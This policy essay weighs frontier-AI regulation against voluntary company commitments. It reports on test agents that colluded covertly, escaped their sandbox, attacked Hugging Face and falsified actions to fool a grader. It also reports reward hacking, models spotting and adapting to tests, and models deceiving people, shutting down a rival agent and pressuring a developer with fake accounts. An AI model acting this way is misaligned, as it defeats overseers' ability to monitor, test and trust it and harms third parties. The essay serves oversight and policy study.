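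A company may revise a promise to improve it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the companies' commitments to early versions of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He thinks that matching the thoroughness of nuclear risk assessment could take decades, and that critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they leave open. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. His argument explains why the frameworks change so often, but not why all three companies made some of their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Competition causes that problem, and rules that bound every developer at once would reduce it, at least inside one country.

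Companies can also promise less when their promises are enforceable. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger critical of the AI companies, takes this as proof in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

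In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a sealed virtual computer, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less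 than a week. About 700 of those 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

The agents seemed to want a passing score. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got them. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues think learning this mattered more to the agents than stealing solutions. The grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

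The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified actions. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents meant to fool the grader, but any inspector who relied on the same records would also have been misled.

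OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent left the first unauthorised message in May, and a team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the security staff who responded didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, after an alert about a separate break-in to one of its research clusters. An embedded evaluator might have linked the warnings sooner, although OpenAI's own staff failed to do this with more access than any evaluator would have.

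OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and it could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment and say they marked every place where a redaction affected their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, so the public must rely mostly on the company's account of them.

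According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. It isolated untrusted code more strictly and expanded automatic monitoring of its agents. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

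### Slowing down while releasing models

The incident helped lead to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, along with OpenAI's president. The accord says companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, counts 308 words in the accord and finds no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The accord also contains no limit on pace, although Amodei had asked for one earlier that month.

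Anthropic went further on outside access. By mid-October six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

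Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on September 12, and four weeks later the company was still finalising contracts. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Mowshowitz concludes that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, mainly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The companies also choose their own evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its federal examiners or limit which files they examine.

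The access has already given the public information it would not otherwise have. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also adopted the 14-day waiting period, which covers research to make future models more capable but exempts safety work. With model generations six months apart, a 14-day wait would reduce the number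 of generations by at most about 7 percent.

Six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei argued, but the delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Even if it had halted all progress at Anthropic, which it did not, the company would have worked at double speed for 20 weeks of a 26-week half-year, the equivalent of 40 weeks at the old speed. It would still have advanced about 50 percent faster than a year earlier.

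*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that treats the delay mainly as marketing, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the safety work is finished. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on October 26, which makes the delay more believable because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties. Securities law therefore gives the public more assurance here than the voluntary framework does, although it has nothing to do with AI safety.

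Anthropic also paused the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse better. But the companies kept releasing powerful models throughout the autumn:

| 2026 | Voluntary restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| August to September | OpenAI pauses some training; six companies sign the accord | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | METR staff work inside Anthropic | First Gemini 4 models |
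| November | Anthropic announces its delay and 14-day wait | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Gemini 4 Neon |

OpenAI said in August that Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. It launched the model by September 11, around the time Altman told staff he might coordinate a pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Companies had trained many of these models before they decided to slow down, so the releases don't prove that the slowdowns were fake. A training delay would show up in 2027, in models that arrive later than planned.

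### Three dismissals and the limits of insiders

Voluntary rules depend on employees noticing and reporting problems. On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

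OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The company gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

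The researchers say the reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In a public letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

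Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. An evaluator may need details about a company's model training that are also trade secrets, so a researcher could break a confidentiality rule by answering the evaluator's questions. The employer writes the rule, investigates the breach and decides the penalty. OpenAI had also fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

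California's frontier AI law offers little help in a case like this. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, but not to METR. Federal law protects bank employees who report possible violations to banking regulators, and a commission with its own inspectors could give AI researchers a similar legal route. The commission would still have to keep the secrets it learned, and some employees might still fear for their careers.

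### What existing law did after the break-in

Opponents of a new regulator point out that existing regulators are already acting. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In August, 15 state attorneys general had written to the company to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. The Federal Trade Commission disclosed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to AI Central.

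These cases may produce sworn evidence, which no voluntary framework can compel. But California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Courts also usually measure damages by the harm done, which was small here, so the award could be tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a more capable swarm. Amodei wants legislation as well as liability, and he opposes any law that would weaken the right to sue.

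Reporting laws worked unevenly. OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) argues that it was uncertain whether the act required OpenAI to do so. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and only non-binding guidance extends the definition to cyberattacks. The act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that led the attack. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A prompt report could have given officials a warning roughly two months before the Hugging Face attack.

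California's rules were weaker still, because three of the law's four categories of reportable incident cover only incidents that have already caused physical harm. Companies often wouldn't have to report an AI agent that escaped its test environment and attacked another company. Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend changes. LawAI suggests requiring companies to report such escapes whether or not anyone gets hurt, and giving the state the power to compel records and testimony.

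### Two readings of the same record

Supporters of a regulator argue that AI companies weakened or dropped their promises when they became hard to keep. Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop development even if other companies continued, OpenAI resumed tests after missing warnings, and the accord that six companies signed did not address the pace of development. Even Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

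Opponents of a commission argue that companies have corrected themselves faster than an agency could have made them. Five weeks after identifying its agents as the attackers, OpenAI published a detailed technical report and let outsiders publish their own. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta also disclosed an incident. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead. This delay is harder to dismiss as public relations than a six-week one, because it gave rivals more time to catch up.

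Neither side can show how companies would have behaved under different rules. Europe can't be used as a comparison, because the same companies sell the same models there and build them mostly in California. Comparing 2026 with earlier years doesn't help much either, since models became far more capable just as new laws took effect. Companies may have corrected themselves partly because they feared a regulator, which would mean the good behaviour that opponents of a commission cite depends partly on a threat they want to remove.

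The record is better evidence about particular powers than about whether to have a commission at all. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so an authority that only approved releases would have had no decision to make beforehand. Inspectors with a right to see internal incidents would have had a chance to notice the warnings in May, and a regulator with power over internal use could have stopped the tests from resuming in July. The conditional promises support common limits on pace more directly, because the companies cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason not to hold back alone.

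## Whether tests can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

A stage gate delays every model that reaches it, and in the economic models delay is worthwhile only when people learn enough from it. For AI, that learning depends on two kinds of test. A capability test measures whether a model can do harm, such as breaking into a company's network. A disposition test measures whether it would do harm that nobody asked for, such as leaving its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to finish a task. Capability tests can now show convincingly that a model is dangerous. Disposition tests are harder to trust, because recent models often infer that they may be in a test.

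### What a model can do

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated computer network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the company's corporate, management and research sides have separate account systems, internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software watches for attacks. A model starts on a computer connected to the network, without login credentials, and has to obtain the stored password record of the research network's main administrator.

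Unlike in its earlier simulations, AISI did not deliberately include a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are enough to show a high success rate, because twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty if the true rate were below 78 percent.

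Models had also quickly solved earlier tests. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had solved, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

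Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

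AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports, because better tools or a bigger budget could improve the results. If a model passes a test, a regulator knows that it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to bring the ability out.

The Zero Energy test can now separate the best models only by time and cost. FrontierCyber, a harder test that asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, can still separate them by how many challenges they solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the top level.

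Even a perfect capability test wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model, because the skill that helps an attacker also helps a defender. Mozilla, for example, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searching the Firefox browser for flaws. A regulator would also need to know who will get the model, what safeguards it will have, and what it does when working alone.

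### What a model would do

Anthropic tests its models' disposition partly by tempting them to misbehave. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and in most of them a model could finish its task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

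A gate with a pass mark of 10 percent would have stopped Mythos 5 and 5.1 and let the later models through. That would be the right result if Anthropic's training had made the models more obedient, but the wrong one if they had become better at spotting tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its disposition, in 96 percent of cases. AISI published its findings on this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

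Because the model suspected a test in 96 percent of scenarios, evaluators have few cases that show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. At that rate, only 72 of 1,800 scenarios would be free of suspicion. Even if the model misbehaved in none of those 72, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as about 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. With 1,800 clean results from an unsuspecting model, the upper limit would be under 0.2 percent. The high rate of suspicion does not show that the model behaves worse in real work, since it may suspect a test there too and behave well for that reason.

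Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because they are better trained or because they detect when they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. During one AISI evaluation, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

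The instructions in a test also change its result. In Siren, another set of more than 1,700 sandbox scenarios, recent Claude models looked or went outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of cases, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Customers write their own instructions, and many will not mention such rules, so a regulator that tested only with careful instructions would see better behavior than some customers will.

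### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against human intentions, from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change partly to tests in which Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

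On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the method while affirming the low risk. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

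METR's agreement is reassuring about July's models, but it gives little reason to trust later ones. The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe becomes less convincing as models become more capable, and the results on AISI's networks show how quickly one dangerous skill can improve. A commission that approved a model on these grounds would have to reassess each more capable one, and eventually it would need good evidence about models' dispositions or safeguards.

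### Differences between products

Tests can distinguish one company's models from another's. In December, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published a tracker with 17 sets of tests. One measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

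Differences this large are unlikely to be luck, and customers could use them to choose a model for unsupervised work. They are weaker evidence of which models are dangerous. A weak model that cheats half the time may only annoy its users, while one serious act by a very capable model could matter more than hundreds of small cheats.

A model can also score well for reasons other than being safe. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

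The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against the worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A commission would have to choose how much weight to give each weakness before it could use such scores to make a yes-or-no decision.

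### The two errors

A gate can approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, the same two errors that drug regulators face. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, of which 2 are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. Then each year, on average:

- dangerous models blocked: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
- safe models blocked: 0.1 × 18 = 1.8
- dangerous models approved: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

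The gate blocks 3.4 models a year, and slightly more than half of them are safe. But it cuts dangerous releases by four-fifths, from two a year to 0.4, or about one every two and a half years.

The balance changes with the share of models that are dangerous, even if the test stays the same:

| Dangerous models among 20 | Dangerous blocked | Safe blocked | Dangerous approved | Share of blocked models that are safe |
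|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 53% |
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 0.16 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 93% |

In the last row, the gate blocks about twelve safe models for every dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile, because a blocked developer can usually fix the problem or retake the test. A wrong refusal may delay a release by a few months, while a wrong approval could do far more harm. But a commission that blocked twelve safe models in a row would struggle to keep its political support, and it might loosen the test just before a dangerous model arrived.

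The regulator can approve fewer dangerous models if it accepts blocking more safe ones, or the reverse. With two tests of the same quality, it could block any model that failed either one. In the case with two dangerous models, it would then approve 0.08 dangerous models a year and block 3.4 safe ones. If it blocked only models that failed both tests, it would approve 0.72 dangerous models a year and block 0.18 safe ones. These figures assume that the tests make independent errors. A model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise the other, so a second disposition test may add little.

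The first test's catch rate would also fall, to 40 percent, if half the dangerous models it would otherwise have caught behaved well because they suspected a test. The gate would then let through 1.2 dangerous models a year and still block 1.8 safe ones.

Nobody knows the real rates. Doctors can measure how many cancers a scan misses because later examinations reveal who had cancer, but researchers have no comparable set of frontier models known to be dangerous. They can train a hidden fault into a model and see whether a test finds it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by accident. Without a better check, the 80 percent in this example could be far too high.

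### How long tests take

A capability test can take only a few days. AISI tested the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI. A test of that length would fit within the 30 days of government access in Trump's voluntary scheme.

Judging a company's whole case for safety takes much longer. METR's October review came 67 days after Anthropic's August report, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. METR also took more than two months to review the February report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. A review of about 67 days would fit within the 75-day waiting period that Amodei proposes only if the company had its evidence ready when the wait began.

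New tests take the longest to build. The Zero Energy test took five months to build and was useful for one round of testing. If that became normal, a regulator would need to have several harder tests in development at all times.

The commission would also need a safe place to run the tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting in August that agents had acted against real people, and it resumed most of its work around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during the pause. If the law had required those tests, the government would have had to hold the model back for weeks or approve it without them.

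### Whether computing power should still trigger a test

Several of the laws and bills use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models they cover. This is useful mainly because a company can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts, when there is no model to test.

But if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Lowering the threshold to match would cover a growing number of ordinary models.

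The computing power used to train a model also indicates little about the finished product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 took the same computing power to train because they share one underlying model, but they pose different risks to the public. Fable, which anyone can use, blocks most high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests, and Mythos is for approved users. If crossing a computing-power threshold led only to a test at release, the test would come too late for the risks that, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), now emerge during development.

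Computing power is still a sound trigger for telling a regulator that a large model is coming, but it is a poor way to decide how much testing the model needs. A short capability test partway through training would be better. A model that completed The Last Ones, for instance, could go on to the harder simulations and stricter security. The regulator would have to run the test itself, because a company that wanted to avoid further checks would have little reason to bring out its model's best performance. It would also have to repeat the test after further training. The first version of Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower, but the later version, nominally the same model, did.

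### Better tests and false comfort

Supporters of a commission can accept most of these criticisms and reply that weak tests are a reason to create the commission. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might stop its own product. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) say better tools to measure safety are urgently needed. A regulator funded by licence fees could pay for them.

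Public money can produce good tests without a licensing power, as it has in Britain. AISI had run two years of government-led testing by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and that programme produced Zero Energy. A power to refuse licences would add the right to demand a model, its training records and enough time to test it, but would not by itself solve the problem of models that recognise tests.

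Opponents worry that a weak approval process would make people careless. A hospital that would have checked a model thoroughly might rely on the government's approval instead, and a developer might cut its own testing to what the law requires. AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Official approval could give people the impression that such evidence exists.

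This worry is more serious when the gate misses many dangerous models. Suppose that without a gate, customers' own precautions prevent harm from one of the two dangerous models a year, and the other does harm. A gate that catches 40 percent lets 1.2 dangerous models through. If customers stayed as careful as before, 0.6 would do harm. If they relaxed so much that their precautions worked only a tenth of the time, 1.08 would do harm, slightly more than with no gate. A gate that catches 80 percent cannot backfire in this way, because it lets only 0.4 dangerous models through, so no more than 0.4 would do harm even if customers took no precautions.

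Regulators cannot rely on monitoring a model after release to catch what a test missed, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. A regulator could reduce false confidence by approving models for a limited time and publishing, with each approval, how often its tests had found faults planted by researchers. A hospital could then see whether the test it was relying on had found nine in ten planted faults or only four in ten.

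## What drug and nuclear approval show about delay

Researchers have spent decades trying to measure how often drug regulators approve dangerous medicines or block safe ones, and others have studied how much regulation has contributed to the rising cost of nuclear power. Nobody knows how often an approval process for frontier AI would make the same two errors. Supporters of AI licensing cite the disasters that drug and nuclear regulators prevented, while opponents cite drugs that arrived late and reactors that were never built.

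### The 1962 drug law and its price

Before 1962 an American drug company had to show the FDA that a new medicine was safe, but it could start selling if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Then a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, thought the tests inadequate. But doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, and American women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities. Congress responded with a law that required companies to prove a drug was both safe and effective. The law also removed the time limit on reviews and gave the FDA control over human trials.

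In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate what the 1962 law had cost patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman modelled how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, when the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs explained most of the variation in the number of new drugs. For the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

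He then used prices and sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. The net loss was $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions. Peltzman found little of the wasted spending on useless drugs that the law was supposed to prevent. Drugs launched before 1962 had about the same market share four years after launch as in their first year, which suggests that doctors had not been disappointed by them.

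Peltzman's most damaging conclusion for the FDA was that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as its detailed reviews. An AI approval process that worked this way would delay models without separating the dangerous ones from the rest. But his own data give some reason to doubt that conclusion. American Medical Association reviewers questioned the value of 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. That cut the share of doubtful drugs by about half, although the numbers are small enough that chance might explain the drop.

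The 1973 paper also left out safety, the part of the record that matters most for AI. In separate work, Peltzman concluded that the law had not yet made drugs much safer or delayed any extraordinary advance. He also concluded that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster progress. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters would have happened without the law.

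### How much of the fall came from the law

Other things changed in the 1960s too. Researchers may have already found the drugs that were easier to discover, and safety science had become more thorough and expensive. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have investigated fewer adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

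Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticised Peltzman for attributing the whole unexplained fall in new drugs to regulation. They compared the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry and similar medical standards. Britain reviewed new drugs for safety from 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without its law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two.

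Their fuller statistical models gave similar results. Regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. This is probably an underestimate, because Britain was also tightening its rules and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American requirements. The law was a large cause of the slowdown, but Peltzman was wrong to treat it as the only one. Anyone who compares AI progress before and after a licensing law will also struggle to separate the law's effect from other causes, especially if Congress passes the law after an accident that would have made companies more careful anyway.

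### Why officials fear one mistake more

Seidman reports that in the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drug approvals but none on a failure to approve a drug. People harmed by a wrongly approved drug can testify and appear on television, but most patients who die because a drug came too late never learn that it would have saved them, and neither do their families. *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, applies the same reasoning to nuclear officials, since a power station that never gets a licence can never have an accident. It predicts that an AI regulator would become just as cautious.

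FDA staff told Seidman that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972 because a single official who distrusted drug companies could block approvals. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and America and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost in side effects. The FDA began to remove the bottlenecks, and Wardell said in 1974 that it had improved markedly. A commission whose members vote on written orders, as utility commissioners do, would make it harder for one person to hold up a whole field.

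The same dispute produced an example of the opposite mistake. When senators demanded that Peltzman name a valuable drug that Americans were missing, he mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, while oxprenolol stayed on sale.

Patients who know what they are waiting for can press officials to approve it faster. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. A blocked AI model would probably attract even more protest, because the developer would know which product it could not sell and its customers might see their foreign rivals using something similar. An AI commission might therefore be less cautious than the FDA in ordinary times and much more cautious just after a disaster.

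### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten reviews without lowering the standard. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency had to decide on 90 percent of applications within 12 months, or six months for urgent drugs, and Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997, according to CTV News. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

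Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (one life-year is an extra year of life for one person). They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most 56,000 life-years. Philipson and Sun later valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

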